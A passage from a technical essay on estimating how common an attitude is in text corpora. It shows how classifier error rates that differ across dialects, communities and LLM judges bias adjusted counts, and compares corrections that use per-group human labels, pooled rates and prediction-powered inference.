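The comparison has a flaw: annotators from outside the community helped label the ordinary tweets but not the dialect-dense ones. But Dorn and colleagues found that the African American annotators saw more emotion than outsiders did in almost every category. That should have narrowed the gap, because fewer of the classifier's detections count as false when annotators call more tweets angry.

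Across 2.7 million Los Angeles tweets, predictions of anger were higher in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, with a correlation of 0.27. The correlation alone can't show whether people there wrote angrier tweets or had their tweets misclassified more often. Misclassification is likely part of the explanation, because the false-positive rate more than doubles in dialect, but nobody has worked out how large a part.

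Zhou and colleagues' labelled tweets suggest a difference in the same direction for toxicity. Their classifier's false positive rate (f) was 16.84% on tweets in African American English. Its overall scores imply a rate of roughly 5% or 6% across all test tweets, if toxic tweets were as common in the test set as in the full dataset.

Neither result isolates grammar as the cause. Zhou and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 64.72% of the non-toxic tweets that contained swear words, so part of its dialect gap may come from swearing. Dorn and colleagues' measure of dialect includes two profanity-based features, and SpanEmo and the other models responded to such features more than the African American annotators did. An auditor who needs f for this group on Twitter can use the figure whatever its cause. The cause matters when the auditor studies another source, because a gap caused by swearing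 on Twitter may disappear in church newsletters written in the same dialect.

### Texts about a group and texts by its members

Many audits sort documents by the people they mention, which is much easier than finding out who wrote them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) does this with sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It examines four filters that developers use to clean training corpora and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

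Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 38.1% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 30.1% for women and 19.4% for men, and 95.9% for Central America and 6.5% for Western Europe. By contrast, Hatebase, a list of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% and 5.7%), because it contains few of the words that people use about transgender people.

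These are flag rates, so the usual ambiguity applies. They may also be skewed by selection, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. One of those filters, Shutterstock, is a list of sexual vocabulary, and it had flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences in the set. Nearly all of these sentences therefore contained a listed sexual term, and the guardrails may have reacted to that term rather than to the region. The 99.3% describes only this preselected set, so it does not mean that the filter would remove almost every web page about Guatemala.

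Two annotators then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These percentages are shares of flagged sentences, whereas f is a share of harmless documents, so they can be high even when f is low. In the rare-category example, more than two thirds of the flagged documents were false positives with an f of only 2%. The annotators were also answering a different question, whether they would remove the text after weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. The sample also deliberately favoured sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The percentages are good evidence that these systems remove a lot that people would keep, but they cover all groups together, so they don't measure whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

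Even a reliable error rate for text that mentions a group wouldn't apply to text written by that group. One of the flagged sentences describes how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. A music critic of any background could have written it, and Black women mostly write about other things.

Törnberg's results show that testing only names can give the wrong direction for the effect of dialect. In a second experiment, which placed different names in otherwise identical biographies, all 19 models rated people with names common among Black Americans as more hireable than people with names common among white Americans, by 3.1 points on average. In the dialect experiment, all 19 rated the writers of African American English as less hireable, by 30.5 points.

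Dialect features don't establish authorship either. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, their term for the dialect, to read texts from C4, a corpus built from Common Crawl. The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with dialect features in the filtered version were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

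Deas and colleagues also ran 16 filters that developers use to select training text. On web pages, 13 were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in what they call White Mainstream English. This evidence is the closest to an auditor's setting because it comes from real documents in the kind of corpus auditors examine. But Deas and colleagues compared each group's average filter scores without human labels for whether each text should be kept, and the two sets of pages differed in content and length.

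The group labels were also unreliable. Deas and colleagues assigned a page to a group if an automatic dialect detector's confidence was at least 80%. When the annotators checked C4 texts above that threshold, they found features of African American Language in fewer than a third. Many of the texts the detector selected were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the 13 filters may simply have been removing spam.

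One of their comparisons avoids the detector's errors on web pages. It used conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics, all in African American Language or close to it, and 11 of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations. A single f for the whole dialect would therefore be an average over genres and would change with the mix of genres.

### Political and religious communities

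Almost all of this evidence concerns race, gender, nationality and language. For political communities it is thin.

*Outgroup Animosity Has Risen* (2023), a study of hostility on Twitter and Reddit, rightly measures its classifier's performance separately for users of different political orientations. It reports recall, which is s, and precision, the share of flagged posts that truly belong to the category. Precision can't replace f because it depends on prevalence. With s = 0.9 and f = 2%, precision is 31% when prevalence is 1% and 70% when prevalence is 5%. A reader who saw lower precision for one side might wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased against it. For all users together, the classifier found 62% of the negative posts with a precision of 63%, which implies an f of about 9%. With errors this large, error rates could differ considerably between left and right.

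Comparing classifiers with each other can also provide evidence. *Stance Detection* (2023) used three classifiers to identify tweets that minimised a threat. When the newer classifiers disagreed with the original one about a tweet, its author tended to be more conservative. These authors averaged about −0.1 on a scale where higher values are more conservative, compared with −0.66 for all authors. When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Differences in prevalence may again explain the pattern. If the classifiers disagree mostly about tweets that do minimise the threat, and conservative authors write more of those, disagreement will rise with conservatism even when s and f are the same for everyone.

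Accuracy also varies by subject. When Ceron and colleagues had a language model judge whether documents supported particular policies, its precision ranged from 69% on law and order to 85% on environmental protection. Error rates could therefore differ between communities that write about different subjects, although some of this range may come from differences in prevalence, which also affect precision.

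Experiments with party labels resemble Törnberg's experiment with names. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer showed in 2018 that human coders use party labels as a shortcut when they judge political statements, and *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeats their test with language models. The test can show whether naming a party changes the judgement. But most political writing in a corpus has no party label, so the test can't give s and f for text that a party's supporters write.

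There is even less evidence on religious communities. "Muslim" is one of the identity terms that Zhou and colleagues used to find tweets mentioning minorities, and their classifier wrongly flagged 10.24% of the non-toxic tweets containing such terms. That rate covers tweets mentioning many different identities, whoever wrote them. Stranisci and colleagues leave both religion and political belief to future work. An auditor who wants to count attitudes in sermons or on a religious forum has no published error rates to use and would have to measure s and f directly.

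### What an auditor can assume, and how many texts a test needs

The best-known finding is that classifiers produce more false positives on African American English. This is well supported for toxicity and anger on Twitter, but classifiers don't always overcount in dialect text. The direction of the gap differed among the three image-prompt filters and, within NSFW-T, among dialects.

The size of the gap is just as hard to predict. Kim, Choi and Kim trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone ten times, changing only the random seed. Its false-positive rate on dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 points on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 7.4 points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the average gap fell below 0.2 points. That result is probably optimistic, because the same translation process produced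 the training and test prompts. Since two classifiers with the same design can have very different gaps, an auditor can't assume the size or direction of a gap and has to measure it for the classifier in use.

When a test has few cases per group, measured error rates will differ between groups even if the true rates are the same. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups that all had a true error rate of 10%. The best and worst groups differed by chance alone by an average of 9.2 points with 100 test cases per group, and 4.6 points with 400. An auditor needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher than the others', and about 800 if it is 5 points higher. Because s and f are estimated from different documents, each needs its own cases.

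Those numbers are much harder to reach for a rare dialect than for a common one. Deas and colleagues' detector classed about 0.08% of the documents in C4 as African American Language. At that rate, a random sample would need about 260,000 documents to include 200 that the detector classed this way, and judging by the annotators' checks, more than half of those 200 would not contain the dialect.

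## What goes wrong when one set of error rates is applied to every group

Few auditors can label several hundred documents for every dialect in a corpus, so audits usually use a single s and a single f for the whole corpus. Rates calculated over the documents of all groups together are called *pooled rates*.

Let w_g be the share of the corpus that belongs to group g, and let π_g, s_g and f_g be that group's prevalence and error rates. The group's documents in the category make up w_g π_g of the corpus, and the classifier flags a fraction s_g of them. Adding up these correct flags over all groups and dividing by the overall prevalence gives the pooled true-positive rate. The same steps for the false alarms give the pooled false-positive rate:

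s̄ = Σ w_g π_g s_g / π

f̄ = Σ w_g (1 − π_g) f_g / (1 − π)

The pooled rates s̄ and f̄ are weighted averages of the group rates. A group's weight in s̄ is its share of the documents truly in the category, and its weight in f̄ is its share of the documents truly outside it. The counting equation holds exactly for the whole corpus if s̄ and f̄ replace s and f. But the weights depend on the mix of groups in this corpus and on the prevalence in each group, so another corpus will generally have different pooled rates, even if the classifier's error rates within each group are the same.

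### A corpus with two groups

In a hypothetical corpus, 90% of documents are in standard English (group A) and 10% are in a dialect (group B). In each group, 5% of documents express the attitude the auditor wants to count. The classifier finds a smaller share of these documents in the dialect, and its false-positive rate there is six times as high.

| | Group A | Group B | Whole corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
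| Share of corpus | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| True prevalence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| True-positive rate (s) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| False-positive rate (f) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Raw count (q) | 5.9% | 14.4% | 6.75% |

The adjusted count gives different answers depending on where the auditor's error rates come from:

| Rates used in the correction | Group A | Group B | Whole corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
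| None (raw count) | 5.9% | 14.4% | 6.75% |
| Group A's rates (0.80 and 0.02) | 5.0% | 15.9% | 6.1% |
| Pooled rates (0.78 and 0.03) | 3.9% | 15.2% | 5.0% |

An auditor whose validation set contains only standard English will apply A's error rates to every group. These rates are right for A, but they raise the estimate for B from the raw count of 14.4% to 15.9%, which is further from the truth. At A's rates, false alarms and misses balance at a prevalence of 9.1%, and the classifier undercounts above that. The formula therefore raises B's estimate, although nearly four in five of the flags in B are false alarms. The estimate for the whole corpus is closer to the truth than the raw count but still more than a fifth too high.

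If the validation set is instead a random sample of the corpus, the auditor gets the pooled rates, apart from sampling error, and the estimate for the whole corpus is exactly 5%. The estimate for A is 1.1 points too low and the estimate for B is 10.2 points too high, but these errors cancel in the total because A is nine times as large as B. The rates from a random sample therefore give an accurate total for the corpus it came from, even if nobody knows which groups that corpus contains, but the estimate for any one group can still be wrong.

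### The size of the error

Suppose an auditor corrects with validation rates s_v and f_v while the true rates in the corpus are s̄ and f̄. Putting q = s̄π + f̄(1 − π) into the adjusted count and subtracting π leaves the bias:

bias = [(s̄ − s_v)π + (f̄ − f_v)(1 − π)] / (s_v − f_v)

The formula also works for a single group, with that group's own rates in place of s̄ and f̄. When B is corrected with A's rates, the error is (−0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95)/0.78 = 0.109, so the estimate of 15.9% is 10.9 points too high. Labelling more standard English documents would not reduce this error, because the formula doesn't include sample size.

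For a rare category, the estimate depends much more on the false positive rate f than on the sensitivity s. At a prevalence of 5%, a one-point error in f shifts the estimate 19 times as much as a one-point error in s. If the auditor took the positive examples only from A and the negative examples from a random sample of the corpus, the estimate for the whole corpus would be 4.9%. If the auditor instead took the negative examples only from A and the positive examples from a random sample, it would be 6.25%.

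The bias is zero if every group has the same s and the same f, because the weights then make no difference. It is also zero if the dialect's share of the documents in the category is the same in the validation set and the corpus, and so is its share of the documents outside the category. Both cases assume that each group's own s and f are the same in the corpus as in the validation set.

A sample can contain extra documents from a rare category and still meet the condition about the mix, provided the auditor picks them without regard to dialect. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, give an example of an unsafe sample. It includes men only if they own a car, and the classifier uses car ownership to identify men. A corpus auditor can make the same mistake by searching for hostile documents with keywords used mostly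 by speakers of standard English.

Otherwise, the bias disappears only if the errors in s and f cancel, which for given rates can happen at just one prevalence. If we apply A's rates to B, they cancel at a prevalence of one third, far above the 5% in this corpus.

Adding dialect documents to the validation set can make the estimate worse if the auditor ignores each group's share of the corpus. Suppose the auditor pools a validation set drawn half from A and half from B. The pooled rates are then 0.70 and 0.07, and the estimate for the whole corpus is (0.0675 − 0.07)/0.63 = −0.4%. The estimate is negative even though the labels are correct, because pooling gives B half of the weight when it makes up only a tenth of the corpus.

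These rates are invented, but real filters can do worse. Kim, Choi and Kim tested three filters for image prompts, and their results give s and f for several varieties of English. The table shows what an auditor would report if 5% of the prompts in every variety were toxic and the auditor corrected each raw count with the filter's rates for standard American English.

| Variety of English (true prevalence 5%) | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
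| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African American | 35.0% | 19.4% | 4.2% |
| Chicano | 53.2% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 14.9% | 19.3% | 5.1% |
| Indian | 5.0% | −2.5% | 5.0% |
| Jamaican | −7.8% | 13.3% | 4.2% |

OpenAI's service performs best, even though it flags only about 30% of toxic prompts, because its false-positive rate was close to zero in every variety. A low sensitivity (s) does fairly little harm to the estimate if it is stable, but a false-positive rate (f) that varies between groups badly distorts it. The results in the last column are probably too favorable, since the harmless prompts were photo captions.

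### Differences that the correction creates or hides

Comparisons between groups suffer more than totals. If an auditor corrects two groups with the same rates and subtracts one estimate from the other, f_v drops out:

estimated difference = (q_B − q_A) / (s_v − f_v)

Because s_v − f_v is less than one for any real classifier, a shared correction always enlarges the gap between the raw counts, and it can't reverse the gap as long as s_v is greater than f_v. In the example, the true gap is zero, but the raw gap of 8.5 points grows to 10.9 with A's rates and to 11.3 with the pooled rates. The attitude appears 2.4 times as common in the dialect as in standard English before correction, and almost four times as common after correction with the pooled rates. The corrected figures would mislead readers further, because readers have good reason to trust a corrected figure more than a raw one.

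False differences between corpora arise in the same way. Suppose the auditor takes the pooled rates of 0.78 and 0.03, which were right for the first corpus, and uses them on a second corpus where 30% of documents are in the dialect. Prevalence is still 5% in both groups. The raw count is 8.45%, and the adjusted count is 7.3%. Every ten additional points of dialect add 1.1 points to the estimate:

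| Dialect share of the corpus | Raw count | Adjusted count with the first corpus's rates | True prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 5% |
| 2% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 6.75% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 30% | 8.45% | 7.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 5% |

Deas and colleagues found that some filters remove dialect text more often than other text, so the row for 2% matters to anyone who audits a corpus before and after filtering. If a filter cut the dialect's share from 10% to 2% and had no other effect, the adjusted count would fall from 5.0% to 4.1%. The developer could then report that filtering had removed nearly a fifth of the unwanted attitude, even though it had only removed dialect text.

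Using a single set of error rates can also hide a real change in prevalence. A corpus entirely in standard English with a prevalence of 6.1% has the same raw count as the original corpus, 6.75%, and therefore the same adjusted count, 5.0%.

Pooled rates can go out of date even if the mix of groups stays the same. If prevalence in the dialect rises from 5% to 20% and nothing else changes, true prevalence in the whole corpus rises to 6.5%. Because dialect documents now make up a larger part of the category, s̄ falls from 0.78 to 0.74, and the old rates give an estimate of 6.0%, which misses a third of the increase. An auditor who repeats an audit every year with the original validation set risks this error.

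### Prior shift can hold in each group and fail overall

In the comparisons between corpora, documents of a given group and category look the same in every corpus, so prior shift holds within A and within B. It fails for the two groups together because the proportions of A's and B's documents within the category change between corpora. In the corpus with 30% dialect, 30% of the documents that express the attitude are in the dialect, compared with 10% in the validation set. An auditor can therefore have good reason to expect prior shift within each community and still be wrong to assume it for the whole corpus.

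The weaker assumption that does hold is called *sparse joint shift*. Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced it in 2022, and Tasche (2023) gives a general definition in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*. The category shares and the distribution of a few chosen features may both change, but within each category, documents with the same values of those features must look the same in both data sets. If the chosen feature is dialect, the number of documents in each combination of dialect and category can change freely, but the mix of texts within each combination must not. With no chosen feature, the assumption becomes ordinary prior shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) treats sparse joint shift, prior shift and *covariate shift* as major types of shift. Under covariate shift, the texts change but the probability that a given text belongs to the category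 does not.

Tasche proves a result that extends the misclassification-matrix method to sparse joint shift. For dialects, the extended method amounts to solving the counting equation separately for each dialect, using that dialect's error rates. He also proves that if the sparse joint shift assumption holds with dialect as the chosen feature, it still holds when further features, such as genre, are added. An auditor who is unsure whether genre matters can therefore include it without making the assumption false, but the same labels then have to cover more combinations of dialect and genre.

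The assumption becomes useless if the auditor chooses every feature of the text, because it is then true of any two corpora and gives the auditor no information about either. The theory also requires that anything impossible in the validation population is impossible in the corpus. A dialect that occurs in the corpus but not in the population behind the validation set breaks this requirement, and the auditor cannot derive that dialect's s and f algebraically.

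### Error rates shared between language models

The best recent evidence on shared error rates comes from the evaluation of language models, where one model, the judge, marks another's answers right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the adjusted count for this purpose. The estimate stays valid on new answers if the judge's marks depend only on whether an answer is right. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to measure the judge's error rates on one model's hand-labelled answers and reuse them for the next model.

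Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in a setting where the groups are the models under evaluation and the prevalence of correct answers is a model's accuracy. His formula for the error is the bias formula above, written with specificity (1 − f) instead of f.

Fiedler first simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge's s − f was 0.3 for one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other. As the gap in s − f widened, the comparison corrected with shared error rates became steadily more biased. At the widest gap, it was further from the truth than the uncorrected comparison, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often.

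He then used real answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge was Mistral Large, and only Qwen's answers served to estimate s and f. On biology questions the results were as follows (the estimates are medians over resamples, so the last column can differ slightly from the subtraction):

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma minus Qwen |
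| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Share the judge marked correct | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Adjusted count with Qwen's rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |

Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but applying Qwen's error rates to both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval −49 to −19). The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the uncorrected comparison already favored Qwen. The correction then divided that gap by 0.38, Qwen's value of s − f (the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers minus its rate for incorrect ones), which made the gap about 2.6 times as large. With a second judge, the same correction put Gemma 21.8 points behind, again with an interval entirely below zero.

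Sharing error rates between the models does not explain all of the error in that table. The estimate for Qwen used Qwen's own rates and was still 14 points too low, probably because only about 240 questions were available for estimating them. Using separate rates for each model gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an interval from −64 to +53, because the judge's verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was 0.09). Prediction-powered inference with labels from both models gave the correct sign but estimated the difference at +14.9 points, three times its true size.

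Sharing error rates can produce a misleading comparison even when the groups' rates do not differ significantly. On the mathematics questions in the same study, the 95% interval for the difference in s − f included zero, and the models' true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. Yet the shared correction with Mistral Large as judge put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. The correction underestimated Gemma's accuracy by 7 points, of which the bias formula accounts for about 5. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary for sharing rates but not sufficient.

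Changing the estimator doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that prediction-powered inference is algebraically identical to the adjusted count when it has to rely on labels from a different model and the auditor tunes it to be unbiased assuming equal error rates. The better results from prediction-powered inference came from using labels for the models being compared.

The study covers two models and four subjects, so it shows that reversals happen but not how often. About three quarters of the answers in biology and mathematics were correct, so differences in s had most of the influence there, which would not be the case in an audit of a rare attitude.

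### Experiments in which the mix of groups changes

Schumacher and colleagues varied only the category shares, but González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, also varied the mix of groups. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, with positive reviews as the category. In each trial they trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The table gives the average error in percentage points for trials in which half of the training reviews were positive.

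| Products in training and test reviews | Positive share in test | Raw count | Adjusted count | Expectation-maximisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same mix in both | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Same mix in both | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Trained on electronics, tested on books | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained on books, tested on electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
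| Trained on books, tested on electronics | 75% | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.6 |

When the share of positives changed but the mix of products stayed the same, the corrections removed most of the resulting error. When the products were entirely different but the share of positives was unchanged, the adjusted count was less accurate than the uncorrected estimate. Expectation-maximisation, the best method under pure prior shift, was even less accurate.

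Smaller changes did much less harm. When the share of book reviews moved by up to 30 points, the average error of the adjusted count stayed below 3 points. That is small for a category as common as positive reviews, but an error of 3 points would be more than half the prevalence of an attitude found in 5% of documents. González and colleagues also retrained the classifier for every mix, so their errors reflect both wrong error rates and a classifier trained on too few reviews of one product. An auditor who applies a finished classifier to several corpora faces only the problem of wrong error rates.

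In another experiment, González and colleagues changed the positive share by adding or removing only positive book reviews, much like the example in which prevalence rose in the dialect alone. This made the methods that correct for error rates less accurate and the raw count more accurate. The raw count improved by luck, because two errors partly cancelled. It tended to be too high when positive reviews became scarce, but most of the remaining positive reviews were of electronics, which the classifier missed more often. The researchers conclude that correction can be harmful when documents within a category change, and that there is no general way to identify which kind of shift has occurred. They add that the problem would reduce to prior shift if the analyst could see the subgroups, which agrees with Tasche's theory.

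Errors can be larger in data that nobody has rearranged for an experiment. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of road crashes in four US states involved animals. On test records from the same source as the training data, the adjusted count had an average error of 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.27 for the raw count. They then trained on three states and estimated the share in the fourth. They estimated 3.6% for Colorado, where the share was 3.8%, but only 1% to 3% for Iowa, where it was 14%, and practically zero for Illinois, where it was 5.3%.

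In all four held-out states, the classifier gave a randomly chosen animal crash a higher score than a randomly chosen other crash at least 96% of the time. That measure is a common way to show that a classifier works in a new setting, but here it was high even though the counts were wrong. In Illinois, the classifier still ranked crashes well, but the scores were so much lower overall that hardly any crash reached the threshold. Iowa's police file an abbreviated report for many animal crashes and leave fields such as weather and lighting blank, so animal crashes look different in Iowa's records, which may explain part of the error there. The states also define the category differently, since the Iowa and Illinois records don't always separate wild animals from domestic ones.

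One possible remedy is to estimate s and f mainly from validation items that resemble the new data. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) tests this on networks of linked items. This reweighting generally improved the estimates under covariate shift, although it made them significantly worse on one dataset. Under prior shift, it generally did worse than the ordinary adjusted count. An auditor would therefore need to know which kind of shift had occurred before deciding whether to use it.

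Several methods instead claim to predict the classifier's accuracy on the new corpus from its unlabelled output. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that a perfect solution to this problem would also yield the prevalence, and vice versa. Predicting accuracy without labels is therefore no easier in principle than estimating prevalence, and it also requires an assumption about what stays the same between the two data sets.

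## Correcting with labels drawn from each group

If people label a random sample of the audited corpus itself, the auditor no longer has to assume that anything carries over from another data set. Sampling separately within each group also gives an estimate for every group. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the corpus into groups so that every document falls into exactly one. A catch-all group can hold the documents that fit nowhere else.
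2. Draw a random sample of documents within each group.
3. Have people label the samples.
4. Estimate each group's prevalence from its own labels.
5. Multiply each estimate by the group's share of the corpus, and add up the results.

In the running example, 90% of documents are in standard English (group A) and 10% are in a dialect (group B). People label 400 documents from each group and find that 18 from A (4.5%) and 24 from B (6.0%) belong to the category. The estimate for the corpus is 0.9 × 4.5% + 0.1 × 6.0% = 4.65%. A plain average over the 800 labels would give the dialect too much weight and come to 5.25%.

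The overall estimate is valid for any division into groups that the auditor fixes before seeing the labels, as long as the samples are random and the group shares are known. It stays valid even if a dialect detector puts documents in the wrong group, but the estimate for a dialect then describes the documents the detector assigned to it.

As Wu and Resnick note, an auditor who wants only the total can label a random sample of the whole corpus and ignore groups. This can also make the estimate of the total more precise. With 5% prevalence in both groups, drawing 800 documents from the whole corpus gives a standard error of 0.77 percentage points, compared with 0.99 when 400 are drawn from each group.

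But only about 80 of those 800 documents would be in the dialect, and about four of those 80 would be in the category. The standard error of the dialect's prevalence estimate would be 2.4 percentage points, when the true value is 5%. If the dialect made up 1% of the corpus, the sample would contain about eight dialect documents, and there would be a two-in-three chance that none of them were in the category.

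With 400 labels from each group, the auditor can also compare the groups. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. Correcting both groups with the same error rates produced a false difference of 11 points in this corpus.

### Three estimators on the same labels

Step 4 leaves the auditor a choice, because the auditor also has the classifier's output for every document in the group. Suppose the classifier flags 14.4% of all dialect documents. Among the 400 documents that people labelled, it flagged 15 of the 24 in the category and 47 of the other 376.

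The *group-specific adjusted count* uses the values of s and f from the sample. These are s = 15/24 = 0.625 and f = 47/376 = 0.125, so the estimate is (0.144 − 0.125)/(0.625 − 0.125) = 3.8%.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts with the classifier's average over the whole group and adds the average of the human label minus the classifier label over the sample. Human labelers put 24 of the 400 sampled documents in the category and the classifier put 62, so the estimate is 14.4% + (24 − 62)/400 = 4.9%.

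The *human labels alone* give 24/400 = 6.0%.

Prediction-powered inference gives the right prevalence on average, however inaccurate the classifier is. In a random sample from the group, the classifier flags on average the same share as in the whole group, q, and the human labels average π. The expected correction is therefore π − q, and adding it to q gives π. This result doesn't depend on s or f, so they can differ from their values in other corpora and vary among communities within the group. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased at every sample size.

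The adjusted count also needs no stability assumption here, because s and f come from the group it is correcting. In small samples, though, dividing by an estimated s − f can bias the adjusted count. All three estimators need the stability assumption again if the labels come from last year's corpus instead of a random draw from the current one.

The estimators differ greatly in precision. The table gives each one's standard error, in percentage points, with 400 labels per group. It assumes the example's true rates and a corpus so large that the raw count is practically exact.

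| Estimator | Group A (s = 0.80, f = 0.02) | Group B (s = 0.60, f = 0.12) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted count | 1.05 | 3.49 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Human labels alone | 1.09 | 1.09 |

In the dialect, the adjusted count and ordinary prediction-powered inference both give worse estimates than ignoring the classifier. The classifier produces so many false alarms that chance differences in their frequency between the sample and the group outweigh the useful information in the flags.

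The tuned version, called PPI++, limits this damage by giving the classifier a weight, λ:

estimate = share of positives among the human labels + λ × (share flagged in the group − share flagged in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best weight is about 0.67 in group A and 0.18 in group B. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that samples within groups, tunes a separate weight in each and combines the results by known group shares. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for averages, this version's large-sample variance is never higher than that of the version without groups. They expect the largest gains where the classifier's accuracy differs between groups.

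The information in the classifier's predictions limits how much tuning the weight λ can help. In group A, tuning improves the estimate more than doubling the number of labels would. In the dialect, it helps about as much as adding 10% more labels, and when labels are few, the error in estimating λ can cancel a gain of that size.

Results on real data are also discouraging for weak classifiers. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answer to another's, using language models as judges and random samples of roughly 40 to 50 human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for tuned prediction-powered inference, 35 to 44 for the ordinary version and 76 to 96 for the adjusted count. The usual formula gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points for that many human labels alone, so the judges apparently added nothing at this sample size.

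The adjusted count also gives many negative estimates for very small groups. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*, simulated populations of 100 with a prevalence of 10% and tested ten members of each. Even with s = 0.8 and f = 0.15 known exactly, clipping impossible estimates to the nearest possible value raised the average estimate to 13.7%. An auditor with many small groups should therefore add up the unclipped estimates, or the total will be too high.

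### The price of measuring a group's error rates

To measure the dialect's true-positive rate, s_B, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4/0.1² ≈ 92 documents that truly belong to the category. To find them, people would have to read about 1,850 random dialect documents if the prevalence is 5%, or about 9,200 if it is 1%.

The same 1,850 documents would contain more than 1,750 harmless ones, enough to measure f_B to within 1.5 points. The human labels alone would also give the dialect's prevalence to within 1 point, whereas the adjusted count with those labels has a margin of error of 3.2 points.

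For a single corpus, measuring s_B and f_B is therefore expensive and indirect, and it makes sense only if the auditor can reuse the rates on other corpora.

### Labelling more of the flagged documents

When a category is rare, most documents in a random sample fall outside it. The auditor can find positives faster by sampling flagged documents at a higher rate, and can then weight the results to undo the imbalance.

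In the dialect, the classifier flags 14.4% of documents, of which 20.8% belong to the category. It leaves 85.6% unflagged, and 2.3% of these belong too. The auditor samples the two parts separately and computes

prevalence = 0.144 × (share of positives among flagged) + 0.856 × (share of positives among unflagged)

The result is unbiased whatever the split of labels between the two parts, but its precision depends heavily on the split. For 1,000 labels:

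| Flagged / unflagged documents labelled | Positives found, on average | Standard error (points) | Share of the variance from unflagged documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 144 / 856 (proportional) | 50 | 0.66 | 45% |
| 311 / 689 (best split) | 81 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 500 / 500 | 116 | 0.63 | 83% |
| 900 / 100 | 190 | 1.31 | 98% |

The split in the last row finds the most positives but gives by far the worst estimate. That estimate depends on about two missed positives among 100 unflagged documents, and each of those positives represents nearly 1% of the dialect's documents. The best split, Neyman allocation, gives each part labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels.

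Oversampling also does little to make the estimate of s_B more precise. The even split yields 116 positives instead of 50, but the classifier missed only about 12 of them, so the margin of error on s_B is about 14 points, the same as with 1,000 random documents.

The best split reduces the standard error most where the classifier already works well. Compared with a simple random sample, the reduction is 43% in group A but only 14% in the dialect.

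Wu and Resnick warn against calculating error rates directly from such a sample. In the evenly split sample, the classifier flagged 104 of the 116 positives, so s_B appears to be 0.90 when it is 0.60. Its false-positive rate appears to be 45% when it is 12%. To recover the true rates, the auditor has to weight each label by the number of documents it represents.

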